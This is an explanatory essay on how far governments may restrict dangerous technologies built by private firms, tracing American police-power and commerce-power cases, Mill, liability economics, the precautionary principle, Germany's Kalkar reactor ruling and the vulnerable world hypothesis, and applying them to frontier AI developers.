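# How far the state may restrict dangerous technologies developed by private companies

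## The power to restrict private business for public safety

Governments restrict many things that private companies develop. A drug company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has approved it, a utility may not run a reactor without a licence, and almost nobody may own a nerve agent. These rules all raise the same legal question of what entitles the state to stop a company from finishing, selling or keeping something dangerous that it built with its own money on its own premises. American courts worked out most of their answer between 1851 and 1942, in disputes over wharves, grain elevators, smallpox, milk and wheat.

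Artificial intelligence has revived this question. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, can perform many tasks, and businesses can build it into many products. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models at or near the highest capability of the day. The leading American ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are private businesses that spend their own and their investors' money.

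### From disclosure to public ownership

A state can regulate a dangerous technology in several ways, some much stricter than others. The lightest is disclosure, which requires the company to tell the public or a regulator what it is making and what risks it knows of. The company may then continue. Liability also leaves the company free to act, but makes it pay for harm that results. Licensing requires the company to get official permission before it acts, and officials can attach conditions or withdraw the permission later. Pre-market approval is a licence to sell a product, which a regulator grants only after the maker shows that the product meets a set standard. Under a ban, the company cannot get permission at all. Public ownership goes furthest, because the state holds the technology itself and decides whether anyone uses it.

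This order of restrictions is only rough. A licence that every applicant gets for a small fee is a lighter burden than unlimited liability for a chemical plant beside a town, and a ban on one obscure compound costs an industry less than an approval process for everything it sells. The restrictions differ most in who has to prove what, and when. Under liability, the injured person usually has to prove the harm and its cause after it has occurred, while pre-market approval requires the maker to prove its case before it can sell the product.

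### The police power

American courts trace a state's right to use most of these instruments to the police power, which is its general authority to restrict people and property for public health, safety and welfare. This power belongs to the states, not the federal government. The states had it before they ratified the Constitution and never gave it up.

The classic statement of the state's power to restrict private business for public safety is *Commonwealth v. Alger* (1851). A colonial ordinance of 1647 had given waterfront owners in Massachusetts title to the tidal flats in front of their land and the right to build on them. In the 1830s and 1840s the legislature drew lines in Boston harbour and forbade anyone to build past them. Alger, who owned land in South Boston, built a wharf that crossed the line. The wharf stood on his own land and obstructed no ships, but the state prosecuted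 him, and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the law.

Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw started from the nature of property. Every owner, he wrote, holds land under an "implied liability" that the legislature may regulate its use to protect the neighbours and the community. He then separated this power from eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use on payment. When a legislature forbids a merchant to store gunpowder among houses, the merchant loses money, but the public gains no use of his warehouse; it has only stopped him from endangering people. Shaw concluded that the state owes him nothing. (That last step has not survived intact, because a severe enough regulation can now count as a taking, which requires compensation.)

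Shaw used the example of a powder magazine to explain why the law could punish Alger for a wharf that harmed nobody. Everybody might agree that two hundred feet from a village is too near and that two thousand feet is far enough, but nobody can know beforehand where between those distances the offence begins. The manufacturer needs to know how near he may build before he spends his money, and people putting up houses need to know how far away to stay. Only a statute that sets a specific distance can settle this for them in advance. Shaw accepted that such a statute would catch some people whose conduct was perfectly safe. He reasoned that the law may punish acts that are not wrong in themselves because they tend to cause harm, and because everyone needs a rule that they can understand and obey. The same drawback and justification apply to any safety rule with a numerical threshold.

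Building early did not protect an owner's investment either. Shaw recalled a mill dam that Israel Stoughton had built on the Neponset River in 1633. The government did not demand a passage for migrating fish until 1805, and the court at the time held that the dam's owners had always owed one. Shaw praised the "caution and forbearance" of a 1741 provincial measure that ordered fishways but repaid the initial cost to owners whose dams dated from before 1709. He did not suggest that every legislature had to do the same.

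In *Theodore Fisher vs. Patrick McGirr & others* (1854), a dispute over liquor, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court went beyond restrictions on the use of land. It held that a legislature may outlaw the mere possession of an injurious, dangerous or noxious article and provide for its seizure and destruction by due process of law. But the court voided the liquor statute's seizure section because its procedure gave owners too little protection.

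In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the power to how a business is run. Munn & Scott had built a grain elevator in Chicago in 1862 with its own capital. In 1871 the Illinois legislature required grain warehouses in cities of at least 100,000 people to take out a licence, post a $10,000 bond and charge no more than two cents a bushel for the first thirty days of storage. Munn & Scott took no licence and kept charging above the limit. A Chicago court fined the firm $100, and the Supreme Court upheld the law.

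Chief Justice Morrison Waite, writing for seven justices, borrowed from seventeenth-century English law the principle that when an owner uses property in a way that matters to the whole community, the property becomes "affected with a public interest", and the public may control that use. Chicago's grain elevators fitted this description well. Grain from seven or eight western states passed through the city on its way east, and the nine firms that controlled all fourteen elevators agreed their prices and published them every January.

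Waite's account of the judge's role in Munn v. Illinois proved more lasting than the phrase he took from English law, "affected with a public interest." He wrote that if any state of facts could justify the statute, the Court must presume that those facts existed when the legislature acted. It did not matter to him that the business was new or that no earlier statute resembled this one. Munn & Scott had set up their business before the law was passed, but Waite held that they had entered the trade subject to the legislature's power. He admitted that a legislature could abuse that power, but said the remedy lay with the voters.

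Justice Stephen Field, dissenting in *Munn*, thought that this left nothing of private property. The public has an interest in cotton cloth, books and machinery, he pointed out, and a far greater interest in houses than in grain stores. If interest is enough, then all property is "held at the mercy of a majority of its legislature". His criticism of the majority's phrase was right, and no court ever convincingly defined which businesses were the public ones. But Field was objecting to price control. Eight years later, in *Barbier v. Connolly*, he wrote for a unanimous Court that upheld a San Francisco ordinance on laundries as an ordinary health and safety measure. The two sides in *Munn* hardly disagreed about the state's power to regulate danger. The majority's position on price control also survived. In 1892 the U.S. Supreme Court adhered to *Munn* and upheld a New York cap of five-eighths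 of a cent a bushel.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) moved the argument from property to the human body. In February 1902, as smallpox spread in Cambridge, the city's board of health ordered all residents who had not been successfully vaccinated since March 1897 to get vaccinated. Henning Jacobson, a pastor who said an earlier vaccination had made him seriously ill, refused, and a court fined him five dollars. He had offered to prove, among other things, that vaccination did not work and caused other diseases, but the trial judge excluded all of this evidence.

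Justice John Marshall Harlan, whose opinion FindLaw reprints, thought most of this evidence was irrelevant. The legislature knew that doctors disagreed about vaccination, and choosing between medical theories was its job, not that of a judge or jury. A court could intervene only if a health law had "no real or substantial relation" to its stated object, or if it plainly invaded a constitutional right. Harlan also reserved the courts' power to intervene when local boards acted arbitrarily or went far beyond what safety required.

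*Jacobson* is the most useful of these precedents for a regulator facing a hazard on which scientists are divided, because it means that expert disagreement does not by itself defeat a law. But the smallpox in Cambridge was real and increasing, and most doctors accepted the vaccine, so Harlan never had to decide what a state may do about a danger that nobody has yet seen. Such deference also protects bad laws as readily as good ones. In 1927 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes cited *Jacobson* as sufficient precedent when the Court upheld the compulsory sterilisation of a young woman in Virginia.

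### Lochner and its end

Justice Rufus Peckham dissented in *Jacobson* without an opinion, but two months later, in *Lochner v. New York* (1905), he and four colleagues formed a majority that struck down a New York law limiting work in bakeries to ten hours a day and sixty hours a week. Gould, in the encyclopedia entry *Lochner v. New York*, calls the decision discredited and explains its reasoning. The majority held that the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to deprive anyone of liberty without due process of law, protects the freedom of employers and workers to make contracts, and that the state had no reasonable ground for interfering with that freedom by fixing hours. Lawyers call this doctrine substantive due process because it turned a clause about fair procedure into a limit on what a law could contain.

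For about thirty years courts used liberty of contract against minimum wages, price controls and restrictions on entering a trade. Cushman's *Teaching the Lochner Era* begins the wider story with *Munn* in 1877, ends it in the late 1930s, and treats liberty of contract as only the strand that law teachers know best. Even then, courts gave states more room to regulate for safety. In 1898 the Supreme Court upheld an eight-hour day for Utah miners because mining was dangerous. Peckham dissented from that ruling, but his opinion in *Lochner* left it standing and distinguished bakers from miners on the ground that baking was not an especially unhealthy trade. *Lochner* was therefore never authority for a right to make dangerous things.

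The decision still has defenders. The Institute for Justice's *Lochner v. New York* points out that the bakery law exempted pie bakeries, hotel and restaurant kitchens, clubs and boarding houses, which is hard to explain if the legislature was worried about bakers' lungs. The institute, which litigates for economic liberty, thinks it more likely that large factory bakeries and their unionised workers lobbied for the law to hold back recent immigrants, who worked longer hours to make up for having less machinery. This is an advocate's account, but its suspicion is fair. The same suspicion arises with almost every licensing scheme, because established firms can afford rules that put smaller rivals out of business. Judges would struggle to act on it, though, because some industry has lobbied for nearly every safety law, including the sound ones, and a court that struck down every law with a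 self-interested sponsor would leave very few in force.

The doctrine gave way during the Depression. In 1934 the Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that Minnesota could postpone mortgage foreclosures. *Substantive Due Process*, an Oregon State University textbook chapter, treats that decision as part of the retreat. In *Nebbia v. New York*, decided the same year, a state board had fixed the price of milk at nine cents a quart, and Leo Nebbia, a Rochester grocer, had sold two quarts and a loaf of bread for eighteen cents, the price of the milk alone. The Court upheld his conviction, again by five to four. Justice Owen Roberts wrote that there was no closed class of businesses affected with a public interest. A state could adopt any economic policy it reasonably thought would promote the public welfare, as long as its means were neither arbitrary nor discriminatory. Field had been right that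 every business was public in *Munn*'s sense, and the Court now concluded that legislatures could therefore regulate every business.

In *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on interstate shipment of filled milk, which is skimmed milk with vegetable fat in place of the cream. Congress had passed the ban after dairy farmers campaigned against the product. Justice Harlan Stone wrote that when a law regulates ordinary commerce, judges should presume that facts exist to support it and should uphold it if it has some rational basis. His famous fourth footnote added that there may be "narrower scope for operation of the presumption of constitutionality" when a law appears to fall within a specific prohibition of the Constitution, such as those in the first ten amendments (quoted in Blackman's class page *ConLaw Class 21*, 2016). Modern American courts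 have largely kept to that division, deferring to lawmakers on economic regulation and looking more closely at laws that burden particular rights.

### The commerce power

The filled-milk law was federal, but Congress has no police power. Every federal safety law must instead rest on one of the powers the Constitution lists for Congress, usually the commerce power, which is the authority over interstate and foreign commerce. That power easily covers a product that crosses state lines, so the hard cases concern things that stay within one state.

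Congress may regulate a local activity if the combined effect of everyone who engages in it on interstate commerce is substantial. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), when it unanimously upheld a penalty against Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer who had exceeded his federal wheat quota. Congress had designed the quotas to hold up prices. Filburn's quota for 1941 was 11.1 acres, but he sowed 23 and meant to use much of the surplus on his own farm. The Court reasoned that a farmer who grows his own wheat does not buy any, and if enough farmers do the same, the national price falls.

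For more than fifty years after 1937, the Court struck down no federal regulation of private conduct as beyond the commerce power. Then a student named Alfonso Lopez carried a handgun into his San Antonio high school, and prosecutors charged him under a federal law against guns in school zones. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), five justices struck down the law because carrying a gun near a school was not an economic activity and prosecutors did not have to prove any link between the gun and interstate trade. The government argued that guns bring violent crime, which damages schooling and eventually weakens the economy. The majority answered that this reasoning would let Congress regulate anything. The ruling had a modest practical effect, because Congress rewrote the offence to cover guns that had moved in interstate commerce, and federal appeals courts have accepted the new version.

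The Supreme Court confirmed that *Wickard* had survived *Lopez* ten years later, in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005). Angel Raich and Diane Monson used cannabis on their doctors' advice, as California allowed, and federal agents destroyed the six plants Monson was growing for herself. Six justices sided with the government. The Court reasoned that cannabis, like wheat, is a commodity with a national market, and that Congress could reasonably fear that home-grown supplies would leak into that market and undermine the general ban.

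The activity outside the commerce power is mostly bare possession with no economic side, and careful drafting usually brings even that within it. Frontier developers are well within the power because they buy chips and electricity on a vast scale and sell access to customers in every state. A hobbyist who downloads a model's published parameters and alters them at home is more like Monson with her six plants. The reasoning in *Raich* probably covers the hobbyist too, though the Supreme Court has decided no such case. States may also regulate frontier developers under their police power until Congress displaces their laws.

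### How the choice of test decides the case

A law can fall within a government's power and still violate someone's rights. Courts mainly use two tests to decide whether it does. Under rational-basis review, the more lenient test, a court upholds a law that is reasonably related to a legitimate public aim. Strict scrutiny, the more demanding test, applies to laws that burden certain fundamental rights and requires a compelling aim and narrowly drawn means. Courts also use intermediate tests, for example when a law discriminates by sex or restricts commercial advertising.

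Suppose a state makes it a crime to run an explosives factory without a licence, and licenses only factories at least two thousand feet from the nearest house. A manufacturer sues. Its new compound is much more stable than dynamite, it has test results showing that eight hundred feet would be ample, and it argues that earth banks around the building would protect the neighbours better than distance.

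Under rational-basis review the manufacturer loses, probably before trial. The judge asks whether a legislator could reasonably have believed that distance saves lives, and one could, because blasts weaken with distance. The state does not have to produce a study or show that it considered earth banks, and the rule can be stricter than this compound needs. To win, the manufacturer would have to rule out every reason that could support the law, including reasons no legislator mentioned.

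If the judge applied strict scrutiny to the same licence, the state would have to prove that the licence serves a compelling aim and is narrowly drawn. Protecting lives is a compelling aim. The manufacturer's evidence would matter in deciding whether the licence is narrowly drawn, because the state would have to explain why it requires two thousand feet for every compound instead of limiting the quantity on site or requiring the banks. If a less restrictive rule would protect the neighbours equally well, the state would lose. With good records of past explosions it might still win, but most laws that face this test fail it.

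No American court would apply strict scrutiny to an ordinary licence for an explosives factory, because running a factory is not a fundamental right. Courts would apply it if the state refused licences to Catholics, or required a licence to publish a book on the chemistry of explosives. The explosives are just as dangerous in those cases, but the state has burdened a different liberty. Lawyers in such disputes therefore argue first about whether a law restricts a product or speech, and whoever wins that argument usually wins the case.

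Courts sometimes strike down business regulations under rational-basis review. Erteschik and Durnovich, in *Economic Liberty Challenges In the 21st Century*, agree that most lawyers learned to expect challenges to such regulations to fail, but they describe a flurry of recent successes and think that the law has changed dramatically. That seems too strong for dangerous products. The best-known winners include Benedictine monks in Louisiana, whom the state had forbidden to sell plain wooden caskets without a funeral director's licence. A federal appeals court found no rational connection between that rule and health, safety or protection from fraud. Courts will find such a connection much more easily when the rules cover explosives, medicines or pathogens.

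### Where the limits lie now

A frontier developer that challenged a licensing law for interfering with its freedom to do business would therefore almost certainly lose. A better argument is that the law restricts speech. If judges came to treat a model's code, parameters or output as expression, the law would have to pass stricter tests. Another is that the law goes so far that it takes the company's property, and the state must pay for it.

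In the old cases, Shaw and Waite deferred to legislatures that had passed statutes, and even the Cambridge board of health acted under a statute that specified when it could require vaccination. An agency or a president who restricts a technology without such a statute cannot simply claim the same deference, however real the danger is.

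## When a state may act before harm is proved

A legislature can have the constitutional power to restrict a technology and still lack a good reason to use it. Its reasons are hardest to state when nothing has gone wrong yet, because the law then stops a company that has injured nobody. The usual argument for acting early has four premises:

1. The activity could seriously harm people who have not agreed to the risk.
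2. The prospect of paying for harm afterwards will not make the company careful enough.
3. The restriction costs less than the harm it prevents.
4. The state can judge all this well enough to act on it.

Risk to other people can justify state action before harm is proved, but a climber who risks only his own life gives the state no such reason to stop him. A delivery firm may damage other people's cars, but it can pay for the damage, so the law can let it operate and hold it liable afterwards. It is harder to test whether a restriction is worth its cost and whether the state can judge the danger well, since both depend on estimates of an accident that has not happened.

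### Mill and the sale of poisons

*On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, is the best-known source for the premise about harm to others. Mill held that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to other people, not for the adult's own good. He wrote that "damage, or probability of damage" to others could justify interference, so the harm need not have happened already. But he denied that harm always justifies it. For example, he thought society should not intervene to help people who lose a competitive examination, even though the winner's success harms them.

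Mill gave companies less protection than people often suppose. He called trade a social act, which society may in principle control because it affects others. He defended free trade on the separate ground that it produces cheaper and better goods. He thought it undeniable that the state could legitimately enforce rules against adulterated food or unsafe workplaces. He also argued that a law that makes a product hard to get infringes the buyer's liberty, not the seller's.

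Mill used poisons as an example. If people bought them only to commit murder, he argued, the state could rightly ban their manufacture and sale. But poisons also have innocent and useful purposes, and a ban would prevent those uses too. Mill accepted a compulsory warning label, because no buyer can wish not to know that the contents are poisonous. He rejected a rule requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, since it would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses. He preferred a register in which the seller recorded the time of sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quality and quantity, and the stated purpose. Where the buyer had no prescription, the law might also require a witness. These rules would delay honest buyers by only a few minutes but make it hard for a poisoner to escape detection.

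Mill preferred such light measures because he distrusted the state's power to prevent crime. He wrote that this power is far more open to abuse than the power to punish, because almost any legitimate freedom can fairly be described as making some crime easier.

Mill's register of poison sales works because the police can catch a poisoner, who fears being caught and has probably killed only one or two people. It fails against a buyer who can kill a whole city or does not care about punishment. Mill discussed uncertain danger in the case of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. He concluded that unless the danger is certain, an officer should only warn the man, because he alone can judge whether the crossing is worth the risk. That reasoning depends on the risk being his own. The neighbours of a chemical plant did not choose their risk, and Mill gave no rule for how probable their injury must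 be before the state may step in.

### Why liability may not be enough

Economists have come closer to a rule by asking when the threat of lawsuits can replace regulation. A company that expects to pay in full for any harm it causes has reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, without an official telling it which ones to take. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability works better than safety rules set in advance.

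Whether the state should regulate before harm is proved depends partly on who knows more about the risk. Usually the company does, which favours holding it liable after harm occurs, because a regulator who knows less will demand the wrong precautions. The state has the advantage when understanding a hazard takes research that no single company has reason to pay for, or intelligence that only a government holds.

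Another consideration is whether the company could pay for the harm it might cause. A firm cannot lose more than it owns, so liability gives it no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. Liability is also weaker when the firm might escape a lawsuit. Victims may each lose too little to sue, an illness may appear decades later, or nobody may be able to prove which factory caused it.

Administrative cost, the last of the four, generally favours liability because courts deal only with accidents that happen, whereas a regulator must inspect careful and careless firms alike every year.

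Shavell thought that societies had, on the whole, chosen rationally between liability and safety regulation. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he showed why neither is reliably better. Regulators lack perfect information, and liability deters less when injurers may not be sued or may be unable to pay, so he recommended using both in most cases.

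The problem of firms being unable to pay for the harm they cause becomes extreme when the possible harm is very large. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and a $1 billion precaution would halve that risk.

| | Without the precaution | With it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Firm's expected liability | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |

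The precaution costs $1 billion and would gain society $5 billion. The firm would gain only $50 million from it, because the most it can lose in court is its own $10 billion. Liability alone would therefore not lead the firm to take the precaution, even if courts caught every wrongdoer.

Liability starts to work before a firm is worth $1 trillion. Halving the risk cuts the owners' expected loss by half a percent of what they stand to lose, which is $1 billion for a firm worth $200 billion. Any firm worth more than $200 billion would buy this precaution out of self-interest.

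Some AI developers may now exceed that figure. An autumn 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, cites a New York Times report that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. But a company that caused a trillion-dollar disaster could pay victims much less than its earlier valuation suggests, because market value is mostly a forecast of future profits, and the company could no longer expect many.

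The article itself makes a more basic objection. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and the state grants them this privilege on the assumption that insurance, regulation or compensation will deal with the harm their company does to others. The usual means of compensation all depend on somebody being able to pay afterwards, and nobody could pay for an existential catastrophe. The article therefore concludes that only licensing, independent testing and a power to halt the activity will work. This is right about extinction, but the article gives too little attention to disasters that kill thousands and leave a functioning legal system. For those, the state can require insurance or a bond, as it does for nuclear reactors, so that the owners bear more of the risk.

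Courts could also try to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. The American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If a developer's system caused modest harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe, the developer would pay punitive damages reflecting the larger harm, which it could never have paid for. This would solve much of the problem described above, but only if a modest accident came before the catastrophe.

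The arithmetic also leaves out every motive except money. Executives face the same dangers as everyone else and care about their reputations, and some are conscientious. A careful firm may buy the billion-dollar precaution anyway, but it still has a reason to want the rule, because without it competitors can avoid the cost.

### What the restriction costs

The same figures can be used to test the premise about cost. If the precaution halves the risk, its expected savings exceed its cost whenever the risk is above 0.2%, because half of 0.2% of $1 trillion is $1 billion. A regulator who believes the risk is 1% still does some good if it is really 0.3%. If it is really one in ten thousand, the rule costs $1 billion and prevents only $50 million in expected losses.

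A ban needs much more justification than a precaution. Suppose the activity brings the public $30 billion in benefits. After subtracting expected harm, the public gains $20 billion with no restriction, $24 billion with the precaution, and nothing with a ban. A 1% risk of a trillion-dollar disaster therefore justifies the precaution but not the ban, unless the public has reason to give a single huge loss more weight than its expected value. It often does, because a society that loses a trillion dollars at once may be unable to rebuild.

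This calculation requires a probability. Engineers can estimate one for a reactor from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but for a technology with no accident record, the 1% may be little better than a guess. The question is then what a government should do without a reliable estimate.

### The precautionary principle

One answer is the precautionary principle, which has versions of very different strength. The 1992 Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference on environment and development, contains a mild version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The strictest version forbids any activity that might endanger health or safety until its proponents prove it harmless.

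The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strict version of the precautionary principle cannot guide anyone, because it forbids any step that might cause serious harm, and both acting and not acting might. Restricting nuclear power may mean burning more coal, which kills people through air pollution, and a slow drug regulator leaves some patients to die untreated. Sunstein thought people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. In his account, they fear losing what they have more than they regret missing a gain, and a vivid recent accident draws their attention away from less dramatic dangers.

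Defenders of the precautionary principle have replied to Sunstein in two main ways. The first is that few laws contain the strong version he attacked. He did not object to the Rio wording, under which uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures, but that version settles little because everything depends on what counts as cost-effective. The second reply comes from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who tried in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) to keep the strong rule and limit it to the cases that suit it. He argued that a government should choose the course with the least bad worst outcome when it has no reliable probabilities, when the alternatives carry outcomes that people could hardly accept, and when playing safe means giving up little that they care about. The feared outcome must also be realistic. This avoids the paralysis Sunstein objected to, and he accepted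 something similar for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. But the condition about giving up little excludes many important disputes, because people who expect a technology to cure diseases will deny that forgoing it is a small loss.

A bolder argument treats the worst outcome as infinitely bad, so even a tiny chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026), an essay on AI governance, calls this theoretically sound but doubts that it tells us much about AI, because research would continue in authoritarian states if democracies stopped, and powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. The argument is weaker in theory than the essay allows. If any chance of extinction counts as an infinite loss, then a ban that slightly raises the chance of extinction by pandemic is also an infinite loss, and the argument cannot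 rank the ban against the technology. This is Sunstein's objection in mathematical form. Treating extinction as a very large finite loss avoids this problem, but then the probabilities matter again.

### Proportionality in European law

The European Union uses a moderate form of the precautionary principle. Under the European Commission's 2000 guidance, officials should examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting, and review their measures as the science develops. Winter and Bullock note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models relies on this version.

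European courts then test such measures for proportionality. A measure must be suitable, meaning that it can achieve its aim, and necessary, meaning that a less burdensome measure would not work as well. The burden must also be reasonable in relation to the aim. The explosives manufacturer who loses under rational-basis review would have an arguable case here, because a European judge would have to ask whether a shorter distance and an earth bank would protect the neighbours equally well. The manufacturer might still lose, because EU judges allow legislators wide latitude on complex scientific and political questions and usually intervene only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate.

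In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance upheld an EU ban based on incomplete science. The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow, for fear that resistant bacteria would pass to people. Its own scientific committee had advised that the drug posed no immediate risk, and Pfizer, the only producer, sued. The court held that the authorities need not wait until the danger was fully apparent, and could depart from their experts' advice if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. But it also held that a purely hypothetical risk, without scientific support, could not justify a ban. The state therefore has more room to act than if it had to prove harm, but less than it would have under the strict precautionary principle.

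### The Kalkar reactor

The leading German decision on uncertain technological danger arose from a lawsuit by a citizen who wanted the state to restrict more. In December 1972 the authorities issued a first partial construction permit for a prototype fast-breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes, at Kalkar near the Dutch border. An industrial consortium had developed the design with considerable support from the German, Belgian and Dutch governments. A farmer who owned land within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked. The appeal court was alarmed by the possible effects of using plutonium on public safety and citizens' rights. It thought parliament should have set more specific criteria for breeder reactors than those in the Atomic Energy Act of 1959, and referred the matter to the Constitutional Court.

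In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act. The court held that the legislature must make all the crucial decisions itself in fundamental areas, especially where the state regulates basic rights. Whether to allow nuclear power is such a decision because it affects every citizen's freedom and living conditions. Parliament had made that decision by passing the Act, which covered fast breeder reactors, and it did not also have to declare that it accepted the risks of the one at Kalkar.

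The Act required every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology", which the farmer's side thought too vague. The judges compared this standard with two others. A law can require companies to follow generally recognised technical rules, which a court can easily identify by asking what most practitioners do, but these rules lag behind new discoveries. It can instead require the state of the art, which is more current but harder to establish. The Act's reference to scientific knowledge goes further than both. The environmental lawyer Gerd Winter explains in *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany* (2013) that the authorities must refuse the licence if scientific knowledge shows that more safety is needed than engineers can deliver. They must also consider the views of dissenting scientists, and the operator has to supply the evidence.

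The court preferred this open standard to a fixed number because a number would go out of date and leave people less safe. Chief Justice Shaw had favored a fixed distance for gunpowder. With a fixed distance, the company knows exactly what it must do, but the rule stays the same even after the distance has become wrong. The German standard changes as the science does, which leaves the company unsure what it will have to do next year.

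The most influential part of the judgment concerned the risk that remains after every required precaution has been taken. An accident must be as unlikely as possible, and the graver the potential harm, the less likely it must be, but the law need not require absolute certainty that none will happen. The court reasoned that requiring absolute safety would ignore the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost every licensed use of technology. Citizens therefore have to bear a residual risk, which the court called socially adequate and whose limit it set by "practical reason".

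That phrase is too vague to apply without a number, so regulators used one. Winter reports that experts commonly treated the worst accident, a core meltdown with a leak in the containment, as negligible if its likelihood was below about one in a million per reactor per year. For 17 reactors running 32 years each, that is roughly one chance in 1,800 over the whole period. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the authorities accepted that such a failure was more likely than they had assumed. In 2008 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that terrorist attacks were not part of the residual risk, so operators had to guard against them.

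Under Kalkar, a vote in parliament replaces the consent of each neighbour. This is reasonable, because no large technology could get everyone's agreement, but it is somewhat weaker than it looks. While parliament decided that Germany could have reactors, the court left the executive to decide how much risk was acceptable. The court also declined to substitute its own judgment for the politicians', saying that no legal criteria existed for such a choice. In return, it required the legislature to keep watching for dangers and to act if they became probable.

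The farmer lost his case, but the reactor never ran. Marth's *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte* (1992) records that the builders finished it in 1985 but could not get an operating licence from the state government of North Rhine-Westphalia, which had turned against nuclear power. The project ended in March 1991.

The German parliament gave existing nuclear plants longer operating lives in December 2010, then reversed itself in 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, and ordered them all to close by the end of 2022. Operators objected that nothing about German reactors had changed. Roßnagel and Hentschel (2012), in *The legalities of a nuclear shutdown*, answered that the constitutional duty to protect life made a reassessment permissible and perhaps even obligatory, since the accident had shown what could happen in a technically advanced country. Gerd Winter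 adds that the governing parties feared heavy losses in several coming state elections. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) found the closure law mostly constitutional. A legislature can apparently stop accepting a residual risk it once accepted, even if its reasons are partly electoral.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Kalkar assumes that there are only a few large plants, which officials can find and inspect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asked what would follow if a catastrophic technology were cheap and easy to hide. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and humanity cannot put a ball back.

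Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real ones turned out to need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He imagined that passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass could release the same energy, so that any determined person could destroy a city. If one person in ten million wanted to, a population of eight billion would include 800 such people. If the police stopped 99% of them, the other eight would still each destroy a city.

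Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent small groups from committing serious crimes, no global authority can solve the gravest problems of cooperation, and people have many different motives, including destructive ones. Bostrom considered it an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

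If nuclear weapons were easy to make, a state would need extremely effective preventive policing. Bostrom described one possible system, in which everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, software would scan the recordings, and officials would step in when it flagged something suspicious. The world would also need some form of global governance, because a single country that refused to take part could let the weapon spread. Bostrom presented these measures as what stability might require and acknowledged how dangerous they would be.

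The same surveillance would stop a resistance movement as easily as a bomb-maker. A government that can see every private meeting could stay in power indefinitely, and its subjects could not undo the mistake of creating it. Mill's warning applies here with full force, because under the hypothesis almost any private activity might be preparation for mass murder. The hypothesis also gives no test for when the state should begin. Since the next ball might always be black, a government could cite the urn in any year, whatever the evidence. The *Pfizer* court, by contrast, required some scientific support for the particular danger. The urn metaphor also leaves out how inventions interact. A new vaccine can make an old pathogen much less dangerous, and a state can sometimes change the order in which technologies arrive without watching everybody.

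Some people who want a ban on the most advanced AI argue that acting early can avoid the need for these powers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, take this position in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* on the book's companion website. They argue that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that cutting-edge AI today needs an extraordinary number of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Officials can control those, they say, with no more intrusion on ordinary life than it takes to control nuclear weapons technology.

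That is a good answer as long as the chips remain necessary. But the same page says that in ten years people may be able to do meaningful AI development on a consumer laptop, unless governments also stop improvements in chips and research into algorithms. Limiting the sale of a few thousand tonnes of equipment is ordinary regulation, but a worldwide ban on improving algorithms would be much harder to enforce and would restrict ideas as well as machines.

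### The case for permissionless innovation

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that people should be free to try new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that they will bring serious harm. He thought lawsuits, existing consumer law and voluntary standards could deal with problems as they arose. He accepted restriction in advance where the threatened harm is immediate, irreversible and catastrophic.

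Thierer's argument is mainly about what the state can know. Regulators see the victims of a harmful product they approve, but not the people who would have benefited from a useful product they block, so they err towards refusal. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had made a related argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He wrote that societies learn what is dangerous largely by trying things and correcting mistakes, and that a rule permitting no trial without proof of safety also stops this learning. Wealth matters as well, since richer societies recover better from unforeseen accidents.

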